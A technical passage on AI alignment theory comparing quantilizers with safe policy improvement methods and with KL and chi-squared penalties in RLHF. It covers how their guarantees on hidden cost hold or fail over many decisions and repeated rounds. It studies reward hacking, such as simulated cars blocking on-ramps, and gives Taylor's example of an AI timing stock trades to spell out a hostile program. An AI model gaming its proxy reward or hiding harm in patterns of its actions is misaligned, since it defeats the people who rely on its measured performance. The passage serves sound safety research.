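An SPI user can choose the confidence parameter δ, the slack ζ and, with SPIBB, the count threshold N∧. The theorem links the three, so choosing two determines the third.

Extra confidence requires relatively few additional visits, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the 25-state environment discussed earlier, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the threshold from 32.8 million visits to 38.7 million. Halving ζ from 0.1 to 0.05, with δ kept at 0.05, raises it to 131 million.

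Nobody can collect that much data, so users generally pick a threshold by hand and accept the resulting ζ, which can be very large. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* reports ζ for a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable bias. With δ at 0.05, ζ is about 41 at a threshold of 200 and about 19 at a threshold of 1,000. In a taxi-driving task, it is about 2,895.

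The threshold also delays improvement, because SPIBB can't favour an action until the data contain N∧ examples of it. With a threshold of 20, this requires about 400 visits to the state if the baseline takes the action 5% of the time, and about 20,000 if it takes the action 0.1% of the time.

With very little data, no action reaches the threshold, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. As the data grows without limit, every action that the baseline ever takes in a state it reaches eventually passes the threshold, and the estimates become exact. SPIBB's policy then approaches the best policy for the measured reward among those actions. It permanently excludes only the actions that the baseline never takes.

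Copying rare actions helps when an organisation collects data in several rounds, because the new policy keeps trying them and they may pass the threshold later. The relaxed version of SPIBB can drop such actions, after which it learns nothing more about them. Laroche and colleagues therefore suggest that their usual preference for the relaxed version might not hold in this setting.

### A cap that loosens as data accumulate

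The count threshold implies a limit on density ratios, much like a quantilizer's. Let n(s) be the number of recorded visits to a state and n(s, a) the number of times the baseline took action a there. The observed frequency of the action is n(s, a)/n(s). SPIBB can raise the action's probability only if n(s, a) is at least N∧, and it can't raise it above 1. For any action that SPIBB favours,

new probability / observed frequency ≤ n(s)/n(s, a) ≤ n(s)/N∧

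SPIBB copies the baseline for actions below the threshold N∧, so their density ratio is 1. For other actions, the ratio is capped at n(s)/N∧, which corresponds to a quantilizer's 1/q. With a threshold of 20, the cap is 5 in a state with 100 visits, as for a 0.2-quantilizer; 100 in a state with 2,000 visits, as for a 0.01-quantilizer; and 100,000 in a state with two million visits.

This limit applies to observed frequencies, which may differ from the baseline's true probabilities. An action with 20 records in 2,000 visits has an observed frequency of 1%, but its true probability could be anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.5%. If some other policy collected the data, the observed frequencies don't depend on the baseline at all. Laroche and colleagues tested this case on their gridworld with data from a policy that moved at random. SPIBB still clearly outperformed the competing algorithms, though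 it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 runs or fewer. With random data, however, SPIBB can favour an action that the baseline hardly ever takes.

Pooling counts across similar state-action pairs has a comparable effect, because an action can reach the threshold through visits to other states. In three of the five test environments in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, some datasets led to policies worse than the baseline. The drops were larger with pooling because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the problem and kept the gain in data efficiency.

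For SPI's purposes, the cap ought to loosen as data accumulate, because estimation errors shrink. Hidden cost doesn't shrink with them. The table shows how SPIBB would treat the thousand plans with a threshold of 20:

| Recorded choices | Average records per plan | SPIBB's chance of picking the exploit | 0.1-quantilizer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 20 | About 53% if the exploit has 20 records, otherwise 0.1% | 1% |
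| 40,000 | 40 | Almost 100% | 1% |

With 1,000 records, SPIBB copies the baseline and is safer than the quantilizer. With 20,000, about half the plans reach the threshold, and SPIBB moves all their probability to the one with the highest score. With 40,000, the exploit has almost certainly reached the threshold too. SPIBB then accurately estimates the exploit's proxy score of 10 and picks it nearly every time, for a true value of about −90.

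## Do the guarantees last over many decisions?

The 1/q bound covers a single choice from a single base distribution, but most systems act many times. A system could rank whole sequences of actions and quantilize once, so that the bound applies to the sequence. Quantilizing at every step is usually easier, because the system only has to rank the actions currently available. But the 1/q caps multiply across steps, so the bound grows to (1/q)^n after n steps.

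### Quantilizing at every step

The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If each of those can be as high as 1/q, then over T steps

density ratio of the sequence ≤ (1/q)^T

With q = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 after three steps and 10²⁰ after 20. A sequence reaches the limit if the quantilizer chooses every action in it with the maximum probability, D(a)/q.

Suppose a system makes 20 independent choices. Under the base distribution, each choice's proxy score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the total score is the sum of the 20 scores.

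| Method | Average total proxy score | Cap on hidden cost, as a multiple of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.891 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Quantilize whole sequences, q = 0.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 35.1 | 10²⁰ |

To keep the overall cap at 10, a system that quantilizes each step can discard only the worst 11% of actions each time. It then gets about half the score it would get by quantilizing whole sequences under the same cap.

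Whole-sequence quantilizing gives less benefit per step as sequences get longer. Good and bad luck tend to cancel over many steps, so even the top 10% of long sequences are only slightly better than average per step. In this example, the gain is 0.39 per step over 20 steps and 0.04 over 2,000.

### Taylor's two games

Taylor illustrates the problem with two independent games. In each one, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%.

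An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64. If all the hidden cost comes from those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the baseline's. An agent that quantilizes the two games together picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up 12.5% of all pairs. Its expected cost is 8 times the baseline's.

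The first agent has a higher average total, 1.875 against 1.667. But a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64, which has the same cap of 64, would average about 1.882. Separate quantilizing therefore has a much looser cap and still scores slightly less than joint quantilizing could under that cap.

The 1/q bound holds again if hidden cost is additive, meaning that the cost of a pair of actions is the sum of their individual costs. Each game's expected cost is at most 1/q times its baseline cost, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the total baseline cost. This works for any number of independent games. For example, a system could quantilize a thousand games separately at 12.5% and keep its total expected cost within 8 times the baseline's.

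### Harm in the pattern

Taylor also shows why the additive assumption can be dangerous. In the example, an AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, it runs the resulting file as a program.

The AI could time its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI. All the harm would come from the pattern, since no single trade has any cost. Each trade has a probability of one half under the base distribution, so under the additive assumption the expected cost is at most twice the baseline's. But the exact sequence has a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000 under the base distribution.

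Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't lead to this outcome. Such an agent ranks each minute's two options by their proxy scores, which are unrelated to the bits of a hostile program. The example is an objection to the additive assumption, under which an agent that does this on purpose would count as acceptable. Taylor left open whether some condition between additive and arbitrary costs could allow separate quantilizing while ruling out the encoded program.

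One intermediate condition limits how many decisions can combine to cause harm. If the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m independent decisions, the cap is (1/q)^m, however many decisions the system makes. With q = 0.5 and harms that involve at most three trades, the cap is 8. The encoded program involves up to a million trades, so a designer using this condition would have to argue that such harms can't happen.

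### When one step leads to the next

Additive costs are not enough to preserve the 1/q bound if earlier actions affect later situations. Suppose a staircase has 20 steps, and at each one the baseline is equally likely to go up or to leave, so it reaches the top about once in a million attempts. If going up scores higher on the proxy, an agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.5 reaches the top every time. A hidden cost at the top step is additive, but the agent incurs it about a million times as often as the baseline does, even though 1/q is only 2.

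In a related result, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty for departing from the baseline's action probabilities in each state can guarantee, in general, how the true reward will change. They get a guarantee by comparing occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that each policy spends in different states. In their experiments, including a blood-glucose control task, penalties on occupancy consistently did better than penalties on action probabilities.

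### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, applied the same idea to quantilization. Kosoy's setting is a finite Markov decision process with known transition probabilities. Each state has a measured reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative. The agent looks for the policy with the best guarantee against every set of penalties that is consistent with a limit on the baseline's average. The solution, which Kosoy calls a quantilal policy, maximizes

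average reward under π − η × (highest value of d_π(s) / d_b(s) over all states s)

where d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, and d_b(s) is the baseline's share. The number η is the average amount by which the measured reward overstates the true reward while the baseline is in charge. The derivation is the same as in the game against an adversary, with η in place of k and states in place of actions.

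For example, suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms at each step, and η is 0.1. We can ignore where it starts.

| Room | Reward | Baseline's share of time | Quantilal policy's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |

The quantilal policy has an average reward of 0.85 and a guarantee of 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.60. Staying in room C earns more, but its ratio is 10, so its guarantee is zero. Staying in room B guarantees 0.47.

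An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. A quantilal policy usually has to randomize, because fixed actions tend to concentrate the agent's time in a few states and drive up the ratio. In the example, if the robot always makes the same move from a given room, it can stay in one room or go round a cycle, but it can't produce a 75–25 split.

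The three-room example is unusually simple because the robot can divide its time among the rooms in any proportion, so the solution is an ordinary quantilizer over states with q = 0.4. In most environments, the agent has to pass through some states to reach others, so some divisions of time are impossible and the solution isn't simply a top fraction.

A quantilal policy can choose actions based on the current state alone, without using the history or the time step. For any quantilal policy that does use the history, we can calculate how often it takes each action in a given state, weighting earlier visits more heavily according to the discount factor. A policy that always uses those frequencies in that state spends the same discounted share of time on each action in each state. The objective depends only on these shares, so the simpler policy is just as good. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy,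 which is best from every starting state, a quantilal policy depends on where the process starts, because a different start changes the baseline's shares of time and therefore the worst possible penalties.

Kosoy also proves that a computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time using standard linear programming, because the objective and constraints are linear in the shares of time and the highest ratio. The robust baseline regret method of Petrik and colleagues is NP-hard because it allows for unknown transition probabilities. Kosoy avoids that difficulty by assuming the transitions are known, so the guarantee covers errors in the reward but not in the model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* extends quantilization to many states in a different way, by choosing among groups of states that each support a high-reward policy.

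Kosoy's guarantee doesn't cover harmful patterns either, because the penalties apply to individual states and add up over time. Suppose visiting room C is harmless unless the robot does it three times in a row. If the robot chooses its next room independently at each step, the chance that any three steps are all visits to room C is 1 in 1,000 under the baseline and 1 in 64 under the quantilal policy, about 16 times as high. Another policy with the same guarantee could also spend 25% of its time in room C but in long stretches, which would make three visits in a row nearly 250 times as common as under the baseline.

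Designers could redefine the state to include the last three rooms, so that the penalty can depend on the pattern. This increases the number of states from 3 to 27. In the stock-trading example, the state would have to include the whole record of trades, which has 2^1,000,000 possible versions.

### How SPI depends on the horizon

The error in importance sampling, one way to certify a policy in SPI, can also multiply over many decisions. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the estimate's mean squared error can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of steps in a run. A common variant that accepts some bias to reduce variation may need on the order of 2^H runs to reduce its error by a constant factor.

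For example, if the baseline chooses between two actions at random at every step and the new policy always takes the first, only one recorded run in 2^H matches what the new policy would do. All the other runs eventually get a weight of zero.

Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by treating stretches of behaviour, called options, as single choices. If two policies use the same options and differ only in how often they choose each one, the ratios within an option cancel. If every option lasts at least J steps, the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). In a simulated taxi task with unreliable location readings, options reduced the estimation error roughly tenfold.

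The same method helps a quantilizer. If it groups 20 steps into four plans of five steps and quantilizes each plan with q = 0.1, its overall cap is 10,000, compared with 10²⁰ if it quantilizes each step separately.

SPIBB, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, depends much less on the length of the task. Its theorem has no fixed number of steps, but 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon. Laroche and colleagues point out that the slack grows only linearly with this horizon if the range of returns stays the same. Keeping the slack constant therefore requires a count threshold that grows with the square of the horizon. For the environment with 25 states discussed earlier, with ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and no estimated gain, the figures are:

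| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | SPIBB threshold, in visits per pair | Worst-case growth factor for importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.2 million | About 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 32.8 million | About 1 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 820 million | About 10³⁰ |

The last two columns use different units, so only their rates of growth are comparable. Over this range, the SPIBB figure, which is already impractical at the start, grows by a factor of 100, while the importance-sampling factor grows by a factor of about 10²⁷.

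Holding the range of returns fixed also favors SPIBB. If the range of rewards at each step is fixed instead, longer tasks have larger returns, so V_max grows in proportion to the horizon. The threshold for a given ζ then grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Increasing the effective horizon from 20 to 100 would multiply the threshold by 625 instead of 25.

SPIBB's slower growth comes from its assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This lets it learn about each state separately and combine the results, whereas importance sampling has to match long stretches of behaviour. If the recorded state leaves out something important, SPIBB's theorem doesn't apply, but importance sampling estimates are still right on average.

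### When each new policy becomes the next baseline

Organisations rarely improve a system only once. A natural procedure is to quantilize, train a new model to behave like the result, and use that model as the next base distribution. After one round, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. After the second, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was after the first, and so on:

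expected hidden cost after n rounds ≤ (1/q)^n × expected hidden cost of the original baseline

If the proxy stays the same, this is a more selective quantilizer, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. In the thousand-plan example with q = 0.1, the chance of picking the exploit is 1% after the first round, 10% after the second and 100% after the third, even though each round looks equally cautious compared with its own baseline.

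Language-model developers use a similar procedure called best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely any response can become, in this case to N times its original probability. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to produce such responses directly, then use the trained model as the starting point for another round. They note that M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-N^M from the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore raise the cap to 1,024, although each round involves choosing between only two responses. Sessa and colleagues adopt the method partly to avoid choosing a large N in advance, and they warn that too large an N leads to over-optimization of the reward model.

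The same drift can happen without a deliberate training programme. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study image generators trained on images that people chose from earlier generators' output. If people choose one image from every K, a round of retraining multiplies the probability of any image by less than K. But they prove that repeated retraining on only the chosen images raises the average reward to the highest level the original model could reach. Variation in the reward disappears, and the model loses its diversity.

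Nothing in the quantilizer's rule stops this process. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The designers have to set any limit on the number of rounds or on what counts as the baseline.

SPI's limits grow more slowly because they add up instead of multiplying. Suppose each round certifies that the new policy is within ζ of the one before, with probability at least 1 − δ. The possible losses add up, and so do the chances that at least one certificate is wrong:

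probability that (return after n rounds ≥ original return − nζ) ≥ 1 − nδ

With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, ten rounds guarantee only a 50% probability that the total loss stays within 0.2. This assumes that each round's certificate is valid for the policy in use. Like a single certificate, the combined guarantee doesn't cover hidden cost.

### Anchoring to the original baseline

A designer can avoid the (1/q)^n growth by comparing every new policy with the original baseline and keeping the same cap. But if the proxy also stays the same, later rounds achieve nothing, because a single quantilizer already gets the best proxy score the cap allows. Further rounds help only if the designer has learned something between rounds, such as how to correct the proxy.

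Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of anchoring on small language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score well on it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each time collecting new preferences about the latest model's responses and retraining the reward model. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" score as well as the proxy score.

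The experiments compared restarting from the original language model in each round with continuing from the latest one. When training continued from the latest model, divergence from the original built up. The model over-optimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of collecting preferences, models that restarted from the original improved in every round. A blend of the two approaches improved steadily but didn't catch up with the restarted models.

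Restarting was the most robust choice, though Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far the model can improve. Most methods gained little after three rounds. The experiment used a mild penalty on divergence instead of a hard cap on density ratios, so it is evidence about drift but doesn't test the quantilizer's bound.

A partial anchor can also work. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each round mixes in data from the original distribution, the model's divergence from it stays bounded. Suppose 80% of the training data comes from the original model and 20% consists of images that people chose from sets of four. If r is the highest density ratio so far, the next round's is at most

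0.8 + 0.2 × 4 × r

This starts at 1, rises to 1.6 and then 2.08, and never goes above 4. If the chosen images make up a quarter or more of the data, the formula no longer gives an upper limit.

In SPI, the anchor is the performance floor that each new policy must meet. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes Daedalus, an algorithm that repeats the high-confidence method of Thomas and colleagues. It normally fixes the floor at the original policy's estimated return, keeps a list of the policies that pass, and collects new data with whichever looks best. Because the floor stays fixed, the slack doesn't accumulate. The chances of error do accumulate, but designers can keep their total below 5% over any number of rounds by starting with a δ of 2.5% and halving it each round.

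A fixed floor protects only the original level of performance. If the floor is 0.4 and the return has since risen to 0.6, a new policy with a return of 0.45 would still pass. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) instead raises the floor each round. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) does something similar for self-driving cars, adopting a new policy only if the lower bound on its return exceeds the current policy's estimated return. This should produce steady improvement, but a worse policy can pass if the estimate of the current policy's return is too low.

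Repeated testing also gives a reason to reuse data. A second version of Daedalus keeps its old test data, so its tests become more precise over time. But the algorithm also used those data to choose which policies to try next, so they are no longer an independent check, and the strict guarantee holds only until the first policy change. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* still recommends this version, on the grounds that the bias is small and the strict test is very cautious. In a simulation based on a large company's website, the version with the least cautious test found improvements after as few as 50 recorded runs.

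None of these floors accounts for changes in the environment. In data from the website of a hotel and entertainment company, the estimated click rate of a single policy fell from about 10% to nearly zero within days, then recovered. At the low point, every policy would have failed a floor fixed at 10%, including the one whose earlier click rate set it. Forecasting the click rate from recent trends gave a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.036 for averaging past results. But a high-confidence guarantee would require a high-confidence forecast, which *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* describes as infeasible without further assumptions about how the environment changes.

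## When is a proxy gain also a true gain?

The quantilizer's bound limits hidden cost, and an SPI certificate limits how far the measured return can fall below the baseline's. A designer deciding whether to replace the baseline needs to know something else, namely how much true value the new policy gains. Because true value is proxy score minus hidden cost,

true gain = proxy gain − increase in expected hidden cost

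where each term compares the new policy with the baseline. SPI methods can certify the proxy gain. A limit on the distance from the baseline can cap the increase in hidden cost, but the strength of that cap depends heavily on how the designer measures distance.

### The linking inequality

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's, so the increase is at most (1/q − 1) times the baseline's. If the baseline's average hidden cost is at most k, then

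true gain ≥ proxy gain − (1/q − 1) × k

This is a derivation from Taylor's bound, not a published theorem. Like that bound, it requires that hidden cost is never negative. If actions can have hidden benefits of up to b, the case Carey analyses, the same argument works with k + b in place of k.

For the thousand plans, where k is 0.1, the inequality gives:

| q | Proxy gain | (1/q − 1) × k | True gain | True value |
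|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.46 | About 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.90 | −0.37 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 9.90 | −8.51 | −8.10 |

The cost bound holds in every row. At q = 0.1, the proxy score has doubled, but the hidden cost is exactly ten times the baseline's, which the bound permits, and the designer would have done better to keep the baseline. A 0.1-quantilizer would be worth using here only if k were below 0.059. The proxy gain is also a true gain only when q is between about 0.18 and 1.

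### Robust regret with an uncertain reward

Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret compares two policies in the least favourable environment that fits the data. Petrik and colleagues take the reward as known, though they remark that their method extends easily to rewards estimated from data. An estimated reward is still the right reward with some noise. Suppose instead that the transition probabilities are known and the reward has an unknown hidden cost. The problem becomes

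choose P to maximize the minimum, over all permitted costs c, of (true value of P − true value of the baseline)

For a single decision, let the permitted costs be the same as in the game against an adversary, which led to the quantilizer. The only change is that the baseline now bears the hidden costs too, so the damage per unit of the adversary's budget falls from P(a)/D(a) to P(a)/D(a) − 1. The worst case is still to spend everything where the density ratio is highest, which gives

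guaranteed true gain = proxy gain − k × (highest density ratio − 1)

This differs from the guarantee in the original game only by an amount that doesn't depend on P, so the same policy, a q-quantilizer, is best in both problems. Moving the uncertainty from the dynamics to the reward therefore turns a method for safe policy improvement into quantilization. This result is also a derivation. For the thousand plans, the quantilizer with q = 0.42 is the solution and guarantees a true gain of 0.16. As in the original method, the guarantee is never negative. Over many steps, the density ratio becomes a ratio of occupancy measures, as in Kosoy's version, which also avoids the NP-hardness of the original.

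Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) provide a precedent for regret over rewards in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They infer a probability distribution over reward functions from demonstrations and sample from it. One version of their method uses linear programming to look for the policy with the highest average gain over the demonstrator across the worst few per cent of sampled rewards. They average over bad cases because considering only the worst case can make a policy far too cautious. For example, a robot might refuse to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava.

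This approach requires more knowledge from the designer than a quantilizer does. Every sampled reward function combines features the designer supplied, so, like SOOPER's cost function, it can penalize only what the designer thought to include.

### A certificate plus a cap

Suppose an SPI method certifies, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the proxy gain is at least G. Suppose also that the new policy never takes an action more than B times as often as the baseline. Combining the two gives

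probability that (true gain ≥ G − (B − 1) × k) ≥ 1 − δ

This is again a derivation, and it requires the cap to hold for the baseline's actual probabilities. If the designer estimates those from data, they must subtract from 1 − δ the chance that the estimate is too far off. Over many steps, B must cap the ratio of occupancy measures, and k must be in the same units as the return.

An ordinary SPI certificate only allows G = −ζ, so it can't establish a true gain. It limits the loss to ζ + (B − 1)k, which is 0.12 for the thousand plans with ζ = 0.02 and B = 2. To establish a gain, the designer needs a method that certifies a positive G, such as importance sampling with a high-confidence lower bound.

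The cap also helps importance sampling, because it keeps every weight at or below B. Suppose the designer has 100,000 recorded choices from the thousand-plan baseline and knows that proxy scores lie between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, then puts the 95% lower bound for a 0.5-quantilizer's proxy gain 0.08 below the estimate. The certified proxy gain would typically be about 0.18, and the certified true gain 0.08. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the estimated proxy gain would typically be about 0.53. Subtracting 0.39 for sampling error and 0.90 for the possible gap between proxy and true gain leaves −0.76. More data would shrink the 0.39 towards zero but would not change the 0.90.

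Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at a ratio cap from estimation error alone. The rarer an action is in the data, the less accurate its estimated value. They show that each action's contribution to the variance of a possible loss is proportional to

(new probability − baseline probability)² / baseline probability

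One safe policy improvement algorithm keeps each action's new probability between c_min and c_max times its baseline probability. It gives every action its minimum, then raises the action with the highest estimated value to its maximum, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. With c_min = 0 and c_max = 1/q, this is Taylor's quantilizer applied in each state, with estimated value as the proxy.

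In a two-armed test problem, greedy optimization was the better choice when the baseline mostly took the worse action. When the baseline was good, greedy optimization did much worse than the baseline. The capped rule stayed safe in that case as long as c_min was at most 0.5 and c_max was at most 2.

### What each distance requires of hidden cost

The highest density ratio is only one way to measure distance from a baseline. Three others are common:

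- **Chi-squared divergence (χ²)** is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the baseline.
- **KL divergence** is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy.
- **Total variation (TV)** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.

Each one caps the increase in expected hidden cost, provided the hidden cost c is well enough behaved under the baseline:

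| Distance | Requirement | Limit on the increase in expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio B | Finite mean, no negative costs | (B − 1) × mean |
| χ² | Finite second moment | √χ² × standard deviation |
| KL | Finite exponential moment | (KL + log of the baseline average of e^(t(c − mean))) / t, for any t > 0 |
| TV | Range of limited width M | M × TV |

The χ² inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the KL inequality comes from a standard formula of Donsker and Varadhan. The requirements get stricter from top to bottom. If extreme costs are not rare enough, a cost with a finite mean can have an infinite standard deviation, and one with a finite standard deviation can have an infinite exponential moment.

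For a 0.5-quantilizer, B is 2, χ² is 1, KL is 0.69 and TV is 0.5. The next table compares the four limits for the thousand plans and for a baseline whose average hidden cost is also 0.1 but comes entirely from an exploit that is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times worse.

| What the designer knows | Exploit is 1 in 1,000, cost 100 | Exploit is 1 in 1 million, cost 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio is 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
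| χ² is 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| KL is 0.69 | 16.4 | 6,800 |
| TV is 0.5 | 50 | 50,000 |

The quantilizer's actual hidden cost rises by 0.1 in both cases. The other limits are higher because they must cover every policy at the same distance, including those that put all their extra probability on the exploit. In the original example, a policy with a χ² of 1 could choose the exploit 3.3% of the time, one with a KL of 0.69 could choose it 16.5% of the time, and one with a TV of 0.5 could choose it half the time.

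A ratio cap can also be needlessly strict. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one useful action from 0.1% to 5% and scales the others down proportionally. Its highest ratio is 50, but its χ² is only 2.4. If hidden costs average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio limits the increase in expected cost to 4.9, while χ² limits it to 0.31. A designer who can defend an estimate of the standard deviation can therefore allow larger policy changes by using χ². But that estimate is hard to defend, because rare, very large costs affect the standard deviation much more than the mean.

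### KL penalties and heavy tails

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the language model close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when rewards have a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy then beats the target while staying within the limit.

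To build one, they pick a high cut-off t and give a total probability of c/t to all outcomes that score above t. Those outcomes contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much the policy has multiplied their probability, and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t rises. Suppose the baseline scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10:

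| Cut-off t | Baseline's chance of exceeding t | New policy's chance | KL | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 trillion |

The policy in the second row is almost identical to the baseline as measured by KL divergence. A cap of 10 on the density ratio would rule out both policies.

If true value has a light tail, a small KL divergence from the base policy leaves its average almost unchanged. A heavy tail in the proxy score must then come from the proxy's errors, and the average proxy score can rise without limit while the true gain shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. They can't exist if the reward is bounded.

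Quantilizers have a related problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, accepts only outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the baseline's as the threshold rises. Making q very small would then loosen the cost bound without improving average true value over the baseline.

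When errors and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true value without limit. This can fail if errors depend on true value, even when they have light tails and average zero at every true value. In one counterexample, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, where its error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from these mediocre options, so heavy selection on the proxy brings the average true value back to 0. Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models and found evidence of light tails, but they suspect that real errors depend on true value.

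If the proxy's error can't exceed some limit, even a KL penalty gives a guarantee. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states it for errors that lie in a range of width M:

change in the proxy's average error ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

This combines the limit for total variation with Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). If the proxy and the true score both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. A KL of 0.02 then caps the change at 0.2. A KL of 2 caps it at 2, which already follows from the range. For the 0.5-quantilizer in the thousand-plan example, M is 100 and the cap is 59, while the proxy gain is 0.26.

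Wahi also shows that the policy further from the baseline may be the less exploited of two. Suppose three outputs are equally likely under the baseline and the proxy overstates only the second, by 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the baseline, and its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's probability to 0.4. Its KL divergence is only 0.013, but its average error rises to 0.4. KL divergence limits how much error a policy can add, but the actual amount within that limit depends on which outputs the policy makes more likely.

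### Correlated proxies and chi-squared penalties

A designer may find it easier to estimate how well the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour than to estimate hidden cost. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. For example, in the traffic simulator, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

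Their theorem measures both gains in standard deviations under the baseline:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies, and the new policy must not visit anything the baseline never visits. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder accounts for a fraction 1 − r² of the proxy's variance, and the χ² inequality limits how much the new policy can raise the remainder's average.

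A quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the theorem therefore guarantees a true gain from quantilizing when the correlation r exceeds 0.60 at q = 0.5, 0.81 at q = 0.1, and 0.96 at q = 0.01.

The thousand plans are a difficult case for this approach. The proxy matches true value exactly for 999 of them, but the correlation between the two is about −0.65 because the exploit is far from the average on both scales. The proxy doesn't meet the definition, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though a 0.5-quantilizer gains 0.16. Worse, if a dataset happened to miss the exploit, the correlation would be exactly 1, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the whole proxy gain is a true gain.

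In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train a policy to maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², using a neural network to estimate the ratio of occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Task | Baseline | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
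| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
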